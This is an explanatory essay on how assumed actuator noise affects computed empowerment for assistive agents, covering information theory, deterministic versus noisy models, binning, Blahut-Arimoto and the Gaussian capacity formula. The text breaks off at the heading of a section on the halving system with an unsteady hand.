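# How assumed actuator noise changes computed empowerment

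## Empowerment, action sequences and actuator noise

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could influence what happens next. It is expressed in bits, and the agent can be an animal, a robot or a person. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents that have no particular task. Since 2020, several groups have also used it to build assistants that try to keep a person's empowerment high without working out what the person wants.

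In shared autonomy, a person and a computer assistant, often called the pilot and the copilot, share control of a machine. For example, a pilot might use a joystick to steer a robotic arm and pick something up from a crowded table. The copilot has no information about which object the pilot wants, but it can judge which situation leaves the pilot the most control. An arm hovering over clear space leaves more control than one wedged behind a stack of boxes. The copilot might also be able to choose between a slow setting, where a push on the stick moves the gripper a centimetre, and a fast one, where the same push moves it halfway across the table. The fast setting brings more of the table within reach, but it also magnifies every tremor of the hand. How much control it adds depends on how precisely the pilot can push the stick, so the copilot needs an assumption about that precision before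 it can calculate the pilot's control under either setting.

### From counting actions to measuring information

Counting the actions open to an agent is a flawed measure of its control, according to *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005), because different actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different occasions. Their companion paper of the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, describes an agent with a hundred actions that all end, as far as it can perceive, in the same way. Such an agent has no control. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has two options, and noise matters because it affects that reliability.

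They took their tools from information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 to describe the sending of messages over imperfect lines. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about something before one looks. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads 0 bits, and a gripper that is equally likely to be over any of four objects 2 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. To get it, one works out the entropy of Y separately for each value of X and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that value. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

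I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose the joystick has only two positions, left and right, and the person uses each half the time. If the arm always follows the stick, learning the stick's position tells us which way the arm goes, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the arm moves at random, the mutual information is zero.

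It is also zero if the person only ever pushes right. The arm's movement then holds no uncertainty to begin with, although the joystick works perfectly. To describe the joystick rather than the habits of whoever holds it, information theorists use channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

A channel here is the table of probabilities p(y|x), which gives how likely each output y is for each input x. The channel's capacity depends only on this table.

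Empowerment is the capacity of one particular channel. Its input is an action sequence, a list of T actions a₁, …, a_T, and its output is S_T, the state of things when the sequence ends. For a starting state s,

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, a_T) of I(A₁, …, A_T; S_T | s).

Capital letters denote random variables, lowercase letters denote their values, and the modeller chooses the horizon T. The mutual information is H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A₁, …, A_T, s). The first term grows with the variety of places where the arm might end up. The second term measures endpoint noise, the spread in the final state that remains when the person repeats the same action sequence. Empowerment is therefore high in a state where the person's choices can produce many outcomes and each choice reliably produces its outcome. In a model without noise, the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number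 of reachable outcomes.

Klyubin and colleagues took the channel's output to be the agent's own sensor reading, not the state of the world. They pointed out that a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a certain neuron in your brain fire, but you will never know you have this control if you never perceive the result. The later work on assistance uses the state itself as the output. For the robotic arm, this means assuming that the person can see well enough where the arm is.

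### A score, and no forecast of behaviour

The formula takes the maximum over every possible probability distribution over action sequences, but the person isn't expected to follow the maximising one. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which brought empowerment to assistants for real users, calls it a probing distribution, used to compute the score and never to generate behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also states explicitly that the maximiser scores a state and does not model what a human will do. The person at the joystick wants a cup, but the maximising distribution may well spread its probability over the cup, the lamp and two empty corners of the table, because those endpoints are easy to tell apart.

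Klyubin and colleagues compared empowerment to money. Money in a bank account is valuable for what its owner could do with it, even if she never spends it.

In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) object that using separate distributions for probing and acting obscures the link between a robot's score and its resulting behaviour. They propose a controller that uses a single distribution for both. This works for a robot that computes its own empowerment, but not for an assistant, because the actions in the formula are someone else's.

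Empowerment is a maximum over all possible choices of action, with the channel held fixed. If the modeller assumes a hand that never shakes, the computed empowerment will include distinctions that no real hand could make.

The quantity in the formula is also called potential empowerment, because the maximum makes it the influence a person could have under the best possible choice of inputs. Effective empowerment is the mutual information without the maximum, which measures the influence that a particular way of behaving does have. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a peak with trails leading down on all sides. The hiker has high potential empowerment just by standing there, while effective empowerment comes from setting off down one trail or another. The paper traces the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy, whose thesis,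 *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), has a section on potential and actual information flow. For the same channel, effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, because the person's real behaviour is one of the candidates over which the maximum is taken. The person who only pushes right has zero effective empowerment, but their potential empowerment is unchanged. Usage is not settled. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses plain "empowerment" for the effective kind, while the older literature uses it for the potential kind.

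The 2005 definition is also restricted to open-loop control, in which the person settles the whole action sequence beforehand and carries it out without looking at intermediate results. Under closed-loop control, later actions may depend on what has happened so far. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, reported that most work up to then had used the open-loop form because the mathematics is much simpler. People using joysticks do look at intermediate results, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt the closed-loop form, whose value is never below the open-loop one.

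### Rewarding an assistant for someone else's empowerment

Du and colleagues train their assistant by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. They add the person's estimated empowerment to that reward:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h).

Here s_a is the assistant's state and s_h is the human's. The original reward covers general matters such as avoiding collisions, and the nonnegative weight c_emp sets how much empowerment counts relative to them. The added term is attractive because it contains no goal. The more common kind of assistant infers the person's goal from their movements, and it can do harm if it infers the wrong goal or if the true one is missing from its list of candidates.

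In a toy example from the same paper, a robot operates four doors for a person who wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal mistakenly chooses B, while one that tries to increase the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't increase empowerment further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

The robot needs some facts about the person to get this right, in this case their size. An assistant of this kind needs a model of what the person can do, but not of what the person wants. In Du and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the assistant has no access to the human's goal or policy, but it assumes that the human can step into any free neighbouring square. An assistant that is wrong about the person's abilities will work to widen options that the person does not have. Salge and colleagues had made much the same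 point about agents that estimate their own empowerment, where a poor model of the world skews the value and leaves the agent with an approximation.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the classic empowerment measure makes no allowance for bounded rationality, the limits on how well people choose. They base their own measure of human power on an explicit model of how people act when they have a given goal. Actuator noise is a simpler limitation than bounded rationality, but it is just as easy to leave out of the model.

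Researchers have extended the idea since 2020. Du and colleagues tested their copilot on people playing the video game Lunar Lander and suggested joystick control of a robotic arm as one possible extension. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, switched to effective empowerment, which can be estimated from samples of the person's current behaviour, and applied the method to the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. To study the effects on bystanders, Yang and colleagues give their assistant the user's effective empowerment as a training signal at every time step. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the environments. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant on the same principle; in a study with 18 people, participants preferred it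 to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. A coding assistant does not need a model of hand tremor, because a programmer's slips are typing errors, but an assistant for joystick control does.

### Noise in the hand, in the world and in the eye

Actuator noise is the random difference between the action a person intends and the action they execute. Examples include hand tremor, slips and mistimed button presses. The empowerment calculation includes this noise only if a₁, …, a_T in the formula stand for intended actions. If they stand for the signals that reach the arm's motors, the tremor occurs before the channel begins, so the calculation leaves it out.

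Research on human movement makes slightly finer distinctions. *The Effect of Sensory Uncertainty Due to Amblyopia (Lazy Eye)*, a study of reaching movements, lists three main sources of variability: locating the target, turning sensory information into a motor command, and turning the command into muscle action. The third is clearly actuator noise. A garbled command is a borderline case, but if the intended action is "push the stick halfway to the right", anything that makes the hand do otherwise counts as actuator noise, wherever in the nervous system it arose. Misjudging where the target is does not count, because the person then carries out the wrong action accurately.

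The noise also differs between actions. *From Rough to Precise*, which simulates a system of muscles and bones, adds execution noise to the intended signal. The standard deviation of this noise grows in proportion to muscle force, so a hard push is less exact than a gentle one.

Noise in the world, such as a draught that swings the arm or an object that slides in the gripper, can occur even if the stick moves exactly as the person intended. Like actuator noise, it adds to endpoint noise. Sensing noise enters at the far end of the channel and spreads only the readings of the endpoint. For example, the arm may go where it should, but a blurred camera image keeps the person from telling. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) computes empowerment for that case, with control signals distinguished by the readings of an imperfect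 sensor. *Control Capacity* (2017), despite the similar title, is about unreliability in the actuation channel itself.

Some of the noise in these models does not correspond to anything that anyone has measured. Chung and colleagues add a small random term to the final state because, they say, it keeps the capacity finite. This is sensible in a continuous system, but the modeller chooses the size of the term, and the empowerment score depends on that choice.

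### Two models of one person

Suppose two engineers model the same person at the same joystick, with the same arm, table, available actions and horizon. One assumes that the hand carries out every intended action exactly, and the other assumes that it is off by a small random amount each time. Both use the formula above, and their calculations differ only in the probabilities p(s_T | a₁, …, a_T, s). Yet the first engineer may count an enormous number of separate outcomes where the second finds a handful of blurred ones, so their empowerment scores can be very far apart.

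Noise may reduce empowerment by different amounts in different situations, which can change how the assistant ranks them. If it took the same number of bits off every situation, the ranking would stay the same. Tremor reduces empowerment more on the fast joystick setting than on the slow one, but an assistant that assumes an exact hand counts the fast setting's extra reach without subtracting anything for tremor. This raises the questions of how much an assistant's preferences depend on a single assumption about the person's precision, and how anyone should choose that assumption.

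## What a deterministic model counts as an option

An engineer who assumes the actuators have no noise is using a deterministic model, in which each action sequence leads to exactly one outcome. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) give a small example in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. An agent that moves up, down, left or right on an endless grid can reach four outcomes in one step, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits.

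The proof is short. Let N be the number of distinct states that the person can reach from s in T steps. Anyone who knows the action sequence knows the final state, so the noise term H(S_T | A₁, …, A_T, s) is zero and the mutual information is simply H(S_T | s). Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over the outcomes, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Therefore

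H(S_T | s) = Σ p log₂(1/p) ≤ log₂ Σ p · (1/p) ≤ log₂ N,

because each outcome with a positive probability contributes exactly 1 to the last sum. The person can attain this limit by picking one action sequence for each reachable outcome and choosing among those N sequences with equal probability. Hence E(s) = log₂ N.

### Many sequences, few endpoints

N is the number of distinct outcomes, which can be far smaller than the number of action sequences. Suppose the gripper runs along a rail and each push of the stick moves it one step right (+1) or left (−1). There are 2^T sequences of T pushes, but any sequence with k pushes to the right ends at k − (T − k) = 2k − T, regardless of their order. Since k ranges from 0 to T, the gripper has T + 1 possible endpoints, and the empowerment is log₂(T + 1). Twenty pushes give 1,048,576 sequences but only 21 endpoints, so the empowerment is 4.39 bits.

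The sequences are spread very unevenly across the endpoints. Of the million or so sequences, 184,756 return the gripper to its starting point and only one takes it all the way to the right. This doesn't affect the score, because the maximising distribution gives each endpoint a probability of 1/21. Choosing all sequences with equal probability would mostly leave the gripper near the middle, and the mutual information would be only about 3.2 bits. Salge and colleagues note that in a deterministic world, giving every sequence an equal chance almost never achieves the maximum.

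Empowerment also depends on what the modeller records as the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. Both leave the same page on view, but a reader who also feels which hand moved has two outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the whole trajectory as the outcome, and in their deterministic examples empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. On the rail, counting trajectories would raise empowerment from 4.39 bits to 20, because each sequence of pushes traces a different path.

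### When every sequence counts

In some systems all the sequences end in different places even if the modeller records only the endpoint. Take the rule

s′ = s/2 + a,

where a is 0 or 1 and s is 0 at the start. We can picture a gripper on a spring: at each step the spring pulls it halfway back to the origin, and the person then either pushes it out by a metre or doesn't. After T steps it is at

s_T = a_T + a_{T−1}/2 + a_{T−2}/4 + … + a₁/2^{T−1}.

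The final state is a number written in binary, with the latest action before the point and the earlier ones after it, so different sequences give different numbers. With T = 3, the eight sequences end at 0, 0.25, 0.5, and so on up to 1.75. On the rail, every push to the right has the same effect, but here each push adds more to the final state than all the earlier ones combined, so no combination of earlier pushes can replace a later one.

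| Steps T | Sequences | Rail: endpoints | Rail: bits | Halving system: endpoints | Halving system: gap between neighbours | Halving system: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.00 | 8 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 3.46 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 4.39 | 1,048,576 | 0.000002 | 20 |

With T = 20, the deterministic model gives the person 1,048,576 options, or 20 bits. Neighbouring endpoints are 1/524,288 apart. If the unit is a metre, the person would have to place the gripper to within about two thousandths of a millimetre to use them all. Going from 3 steps to 20 extends the furthest endpoint only from 1.75 to just under 2, but it raises the score by 17 bits.

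### Infinite capacity

A person can push most joysticks any distance, unlike a switch. Suppose a can be any number between 0 and 1 and the gripper goes to position a. The person could use only n evenly spaced positions, which would give n outcomes and log₂ n bits. In a noiseless model nothing limits n, so the capacity is infinite.

Salge and colleagues' 2013 survey reaches the same result through differential entropy, which extends entropy to continuous quantities by replacing the sum over probabilities with an integral over a probability density. Differential entropy is 0 for a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it falls to minus infinity for one concentrated on a single point. An exact hand concentrates the outcome of every action on a single point, so the mutual information is 0 − (−∞) = ∞. Informally, a real number has infinitely many digits, and a noiseless channel transmits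 all of them.

Daubt and Redder (2026) observe in *C-STEP* that empowerment is infinite in every state of a deterministic continuous system, so it cannot measure how much influence a robot has in its current state. To steer mobile robots away from collisions, they replace empowerment with the largest differential entropy of the final state, which equals the logarithm of the volume that the robot can reach without hitting anything. On 100 simulated maps, a drone trained with this quantity in its reward succeeded up to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without it.

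The logarithm of the volume depends on how far the endpoints extend, not on how finely they divide the space. Daubt and Redder estimate the volume by drawing a boundary around sampled endpoints. For the halving system, this would give log₂ 1.75 = 0.81 for 3 steps and almost exactly 1 for 20, while the value based on counting endpoints rises from 3 to 20. Their justification, however, is that a small amount of noise, the same in every state, makes the two quantities equivalent for maximisation. Someone choosing between a slow and a fast joystick setting cannot assume that the noise is equal.

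A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the empowerment it computes is always finite. Real systems always have some noise, which limits how finely anyone can tell outcomes apart. According to Salge and colleagues' survey, a floating-point simulation has no natural noise level. A deterministic simulation repeats every run exactly, so empowerment can still grow to the logarithm of the number of action sequences, a value the survey calls meaningless. To get a meaningful value, the modeller has to add an assumption such as a noise level.

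The halving system can produce about nine quadrillion options before it reaches the limit of the computer's precision. The standard double-precision format holds 53 binary digits, so all sequences of the same length, up to 53 steps, end at different stored numbers. With positions in metres, neighbouring endpoints at that limit are less than a proton's width apart, and this gap reflects the number format rather than anything about the gripper.

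If every action leads to a different successor state, empowerment takes its maximum value everywhere. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) remark in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that this will usually happen in deterministic simulations of standard control tasks. They therefore add a small amount of Gaussian noise, which they suggest can be interpreted as limited resolution of either the actions or the sensors. For a person using a joystick, this would be a limit on how precisely the hand can move it or how finely the eye can distinguish the results.

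### Choosing bins is choosing a resolution

A modeller can also get a finite answer by dividing the outcomes into bins and counting the bins the person can reach. The width of the bins largely determines the result, even when the spring, the pushes and the person stay the same. In the halving system with T = 20, bins half a metre wide give 4 outcomes and 2 bits. Centimetre bins give 200 outcomes and 7.6 bits, and millimetre bins give 2,000 outcomes and 11 bits. With bins a thousandth of a millimetre wide, each endpoint has its own bin and the score is back to 20 bits.

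The position of the bin edges also affects computed empowerment. Salge and colleagues' survey describes an agent on a line that moves 0.2 per step, in a model that rounds positions to the nearest integer. From 1.5, the agent can reach 1.3, which rounds to 1, or 1.7, which rounds to 2, so it has two outcomes and 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has one outcome and 0 bits. But the line is uniform, and the agent can do as much at 1.0 as at 1.5. An assistant that maximised this score would push the agent towards the half-integers without giving it any more options. The survey adds that the difference would be real if the agent's own sensor rounded to integers, because the agent could then tell 1.4 from 1.6 but not from 0.6.

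One common method adjusts the edges of the bins until each holds about the same number of samples, which makes good use of the data. But if the modeller does this separately for each starting state, the empowerment values are no longer comparable, because each state has its own definition of a distinct outcome. The survey recommends fixing the bins beforehand for the whole system. It also warns against bins so narrow that most are empty or hold a single sample, because each action then seems to have its own outcome and empowerment reaches its maximum in every state.

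### Flat landscapes

A score that is too high does harm mainly because it tends to be the same everywhere. If the gripper in the halving system starts at some other position s, all its endpoints shift by s/2^T and there are still 2^T of them, so the empowerment is T bits from every starting point. In the reward that Du and colleagues use, such a score would add the same amount in every situation, so it would give the assistant no reason to prefer one situation to another.

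Salge and colleagues show the same effect in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, the scores range from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (about 46), with the highest scores in well-connected places. Over 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Extending the agent's sensors can also even out the scores. If the agent sensed every action it had ever taken, each action sequence would lead to a different outcome, wherever the agent started.

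The paper calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Gods who know everything and can do everything see no structure in the world, and they have to work through human fighters of limited knowledge and power to take any meaningful part in the Trojan War. The paper concludes that an empowerment landscape needs limits on sensing and acting to guide behaviour, but leaves the choice of those limits open.

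For an assistant, the flat score hides differences that the person would notice at once. Suppose that the gripper from the halving system is now wedged between two boxes with two millimetres of play, and that each push moves it by a millimetre where it used to move it by a metre:

s′ = s/2 + a/1000.

The wedged arm's endpoints are a thousand times closer together than the free arm's, but there are just as many of them. Because the deterministic model counts only distinct endpoints, it gives both arms 20 bits of empowerment, even though any pilot would say the wedged arm was stuck.

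The count ignores the distance between outcomes, which has caused trouble in a version of empowerment that Tom Anthony and colleagues devised to save computation. This version keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most and builds longer plans from them. Salge and colleagues explain in their survey that, without noise, it rates two sequences that end in neighbouring places as highly as two that end far apart. A small amount of noise makes it favour the pair that ends far apart, because their outcomes overlap less.

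### Many bits in a small space

Ji and colleagues proved a theorem about cases like the wedged arm. Their definition of empowerment differs slightly from the 2005 one. The input is a choice among skills, which are ways of behaving that may react to events, and the output is the state at a random later time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how late that time tends to be.

Their Proposition G.1 concerns a world with a starting state and K target states, in which each of K skills leads straight to its own target and stays there. With probability 1 − γ, the observer reads the state before the skill takes effect and learns nothing about which skill the agent chose. Otherwise the observer sees the target, which identifies the skill. If the agent picks among the skills with equal probability, the mutual information is γ log K, which is the maximum in this world. In a continuous space,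 the agent can have a continuum of skills, one for each number between 0 and 1. Dividing that interval into n equal segments shows that the outcome carries at least γ log n bits about the skill. Since n can be arbitrarily large, empowerment is unbounded.

In Proposition G.2, all the targets lie inside a ball of radius ε, and the reward can be any function that changes by no more than the distance moved (a 1-Lipschitz function). Two targets in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. This limit does not depend on the number of skills or the number of bits.

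Suppose γ is 0.9, the ball has a radius of one millimetre, and the reward is the negative of the gripper's distance from a cup, in metres. A choice of 1,048,576 skills gives 18 bits of empowerment, but the best skill beats the worst by at most 0.0018, so all those options together are worth less than two millimetres of progress towards the cup. A billion skills would give about 27 bits, with the same upper limit on the difference between best and worst.

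The propositions use worlds constructed for the purpose, so they show that a high score guarantees nothing about smooth rewards, but not how often real devices behave this badly. They also assume that the reward is smooth, which it isn't when someone is putting a key into a lock. A key that is a millimetre off doesn't go in, so small differences in position near the keyhole matter a great deal to someone with a steady enough hand.

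### Where counting is right

These objections don't apply to counting cells in a maze. Ji and colleagues prove a positive result for worlds with separate states. They draw each state's reward independently from a bell curve centred on zero and let the agent pick whichever of its skills does best. The agent's average reward is then at least I/(c√(2π)), where I is the mutual information between skill and outcome and c is about 0.8. This lower bound is roughly half the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

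This guarantee and the result about tiny balls rest on different assumptions about neighbouring states. Independent rewards make sense for the rooms of a building, where one may hold the tools and the next may be empty. For two endpoints two thousandths of a millimetre apart, independent rewards would mean that the gripper could be perfectly placed at one and useless at the other. A modeller who counts every endpoint as a full option is assuming that their rewards are independent.

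The guarantee is also only a lower limit, and a state with higher empowerment can still yield less reward. Ji and colleagues compare two states. In the first, two skills each reach their own target with certainty. In the second, three skills each reach their own target with probability 23/30 and otherwise land on one of the other two targets. The first state has an empowerment of 1 bit and the second about 0.57 bits. But under the random rewards, the best of the three unreliable skills earns about 0.95 on average, against 0.80 for the better of the two reliable ones.

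Still, the count is meaningful when outcomes are discrete and the agent reaches them reliably. A wall in the maze either blocks a move or it doesn't, and no move ends a fraction of a cell off target. In the original maze experiments, cells with a lower average distance to all the other cells had higher empowerment over five steps, so a local count showed which cells were central. Many everyday controls are similar. A lift with buttons for ten floors offers log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and a trembling finger selects the same floor whether it lands on the middle of a button or near its edge.

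Determinism also makes the count easy to estimate. In 2014, Salge and colleagues did this for an agent that rearranges a three-dimensional world of blocks. They sampled action sequences at random and counted the different final states. One visit is enough to count a state, because the same sequence always leads there. With a shaky hand, one visit would not be enough, because the person might have got there by accident. Sampling gives too low a count when some outcomes are rare. On the rail with 20 pushes, for example, a random sequence has less than one chance in a million of ending at the far right.

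When moves are unreliable, the number of distinct squares an agent can reach overstates how many it can choose between. Jung and colleagues compute empowerment for a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid, where each attempted move has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a random one. A sequence of three moves therefore avoids random movement only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

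## How noise merges action sequences

When Jung and colleagues' taxi arrives on a square, an observer cannot be sure which three moves the driver chose, because some sequences lead there as intended and others only when noise changes a move. If two sequences often end on the same square, choosing one over the other has only a partial effect on where the taxi ends up, so together they give the driver less than two options.

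For a simpler case, suppose the person uses the joystick to choose between only two gripper moves, whose average endpoints are a distance d apart. Each move's endpoint varies from try to try, following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. An observer sees where the gripper stops and guesses that the person chose the move with the nearer average endpoint.

| Distance between the endpoints | Wrong guesses | Empowerment in bits | Effective options |
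|---|---|---|---|
| 6σ | 0.1% | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 4σ | 2.3% | 0.91 | 1.88 |
| 2σ | 15.9% | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| 1σ | 30.9% | 0.16 | 1.12 |

The last column is 2 raised to the number of bits, which gives the equivalent number of perfectly distinct options and may not be a whole number. Under a deterministic model, empowerment would be 1 bit in every row. With noise, the two options gradually merge into one as their endpoints get closer together.

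Jung and colleagues work through an example with three states and two actions, and they too convert their scores into effective options. In one state, both actions have the same result and count as 1 option. In another, the results never coincide and the actions count as 2. In the third, the results overlap and the actions count as 1.71. Longer sequences add few effective options in that third state. The four two-step sequences count as 2.17 options, and the thirty-two five-step sequences count as only 2.02.

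### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

In a deterministic model, the maximising distribution simply gives every reachable outcome the same probability. When outcomes overlap, there is usually no such shortcut. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published a method for this case in 1972, and researchers have used it for noisy empowerment ever since the measure appeared. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm begins by giving every action sequence i the same probability pᵢ, and then repeats four steps:

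1. Calculate how likely each outcome s is overall: q(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ p(s | i).
2. For each sequence, calculate how far its own outcomes depart from this overall mixture: dᵢ = Σₛ p(s | i) log₂ [p(s | i) / q(s)].
3. Average the dᵢ, weighting each by pᵢ. The result is the mutual information for the current probabilities. Stop if it has hardly changed since the last round.
4. Multiply each pᵢ by 2 to the power dᵢ, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 1.

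Sequences with distinctive outcomes have a high dᵢ and gain probability, while those easily confused with others lose it. At the maximum, all sequences with nonzero probability have the same dᵢ, which is the capacity.

Suppose a person uses the joystick to drop a ball into one of two trays. A push to the left lands the ball in the left tray nine times out of ten, and a push to the right lands it in the right tray just as often. A push straight ahead is equally likely to land it in either tray. In the first round, each push has a probability of one third, so the mixture is half left and half right. The straight push produces this same mixture, so its d is 0, while d is 0.53 for each of the other two. The mutual information is therefore two thirds of 0.53, or 0.35 bits.

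Step 4 multiplies the probabilities of the left and right pushes by 1.44 and leaves the straight push unchanged. After rescaling, the straight push has a probability of 26 per cent, which falls to 19 per cent in the next round and about 1 per cent after ten rounds. The mutual information rises from 0.35 to 0.39 after the first round, 0.43 after the second and 0.52 after the tenth, approaching a limit of 0.53. The three pushes together amount to 1.44 options, the same as the left and right pushes alone.

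The algorithm handles duplicate actions similarly. In an example from Jung and colleagues, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. The algorithm assigns half of the probability to the last action and calculates the full 1 bit of empowerment.

Salge and colleagues point out in their survey that no sequence may start with a probability of zero. The algorithm only multiplies probabilities, so it could never raise that probability above zero.

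### Noise as a measure of distance

Unlike the ball, which has two possible outcomes, a gripper can stop anywhere along a line. The sum in step 2 therefore becomes an integral, which can rarely be solved by hand. Jung and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, which averages over random draws. They represent the outcomes of each action sequence by a Gaussian distribution and draw 200 endpoints from it. For each endpoint, they calculate its probability under the sequence that produced it and under every other sequence. They then divide the first probability by the endpoint's probability under the mixture of all sequences, and average the logarithm of this ratio over the 200 endpoints to estimate dᵢ. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

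The comparison with other sequences is where the noise model matters. As Salge and colleagues put it, the noise introduces a "distance measure" that indicates how hard it is to tell two actions apart. For Gaussian outcomes with the same spread, we can write this measure down. If two sequences end a distance Δ apart on average, one sample endpoint provides, on average,

Δ² / (2σ² ln 2)

bits of evidence for the sequence that produced it over the other. Only the ratio Δ/σ matters, so the noise acts as the unit of length. In the halving system with T = 20, neighbouring endpoints are about two thousandths of a millimetre apart. If the endpoint noise is a centimetre, a single observation provides less than a ten-millionth of a bit towards telling them apart.

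Jung and colleagues used this method to control simulations of a pendulum, a bicycle and an acrobot (a two-link robot that swings from a bar). They added noise to these deterministic simulations, with a variance of 0.01 in every state variable for the pendulum and the acrobot, and 0.001 for the bicycle. For the pendulum's angle, a variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. An agent that always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment swung the pendulum upright and balanced it without being given that goal.

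Jung and colleagues chose the noise level by trial and error. They explain that if the noise is too small relative to the distances between outcomes, nearly every state has close to the maximum empowerment, and if it is too large, the outcomes of different actions overlap. The right amount also depends on the horizon and the length of a simulation step, because both affect how far apart the outcomes are. Jung and colleagues found no systematic way to set all three together.

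The method takes a lot of computation because it compares every sequence with every other. With three actions and a horizon of five steps, the acrobot has 243 sequences, so one state requires about 12 million probability calculations (243² × 200). The halving system with T = 20 would need more than 200 trillion. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) avoid the sampling by treating the overall mixture as a Gaussian too, since the comparison between two Gaussians has an exact formula. On a simulated pendulum, their version also gives the upright position the highest score. The approximation is crude when the outcomes form separate clusters, because a single bell curve also covers the gaps between them.

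### Sequences that end far apart

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv's *Impoverished Empowerment* (2009), which introduced the economical version of empowerment mentioned earlier, clearly shows how noise acts as a distance. Their agent moves one square north, south, east or west at a time in a grid world with walls. It first runs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on all short action sequences. It then uses a procedure called the information bottleneck to sort the sequences into a fixed number of groups by outcome, and keeps one sequence from each group.

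In one experiment, the agent could keep only 4 of its 256 four-step sequences, starting from a position where it could reach four rooms. Without noise, it often didn't keep one route into each room, because the distance between endpoints didn't affect the score. The researchers then gave each action a 5 per cent chance of being a random one. A four-step sequence ran without a random action only about four times in five, and the agent sometimes ended on a neighbouring square. If two sequences led to neighbouring squares, the endpoint no longer reliably showed which one the agent had run, so the agent kept sequences that ended well apart. Some of them used a step to push against a wall on the way through a doorway.

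In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (2014), the same researchers write that relying on noise for such a result "is not ideal", and they propose a different source of overlap. For each short action sequence, their algorithm considers where the agent could end up after a few further steps. Two sequences that end on neighbouring squares share many of these possible futures, so the algorithm groups them even if no action ever goes wrong. This takes distance into account without any assumption about the agent's precision. It would only partly solve the problem for an assistant, since two squares with similar futures are still separate options for a person who can reliably choose between them.

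### The Gaussian formula

For one kind of channel, the capacity has a short formula. Let the endpoint be Y = X + Z, where X is the position that the person intends and Z is Gaussian noise with variance N that doesn't depend on X. Suppose also that the variance of the intended positions may not exceed P. Then

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

The ratio P/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance in outcomes that the person's choices can produce divided by the variance that noise produces.

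The proof uses the fact that, of all distributions with variance V, the Gaussian has the highest differential entropy, ½ log₂(2πeV). The endpoint's variance is at most P + N, so its entropy is at most ½ log₂(2πe(P + N)). Once the intended position is known, only the noise is uncertain, and its entropy is ½ log₂(2πeN). Subtracting the noise's entropy from the endpoint's maximum entropy gives the formula, and choosing X from a Gaussian distribution reaches this value.

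If the choices and the noise have equal variance, the capacity is half a bit. A ratio of 3 gives 1 bit, 15 gives 2 bits and 255 gives 4 bits. Once the ratio is large, halving the standard deviation of the noise adds about 1 bit, and reducing it to a tenth adds about 3.3 bits. As N shrinks towards zero, the capacity grows without limit, which gives the infinite result for a noiseless joystick.

P must be limited because a person who could push any distance could space their targets so widely that no amount of noise would matter. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that they limit the variance mainly to make the problem tractable, and that other limits would suit a real actuator better. A joystick, for example, has a stop at each end, which limits the largest push rather than the average one.

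### The halving system with an unsteady hand

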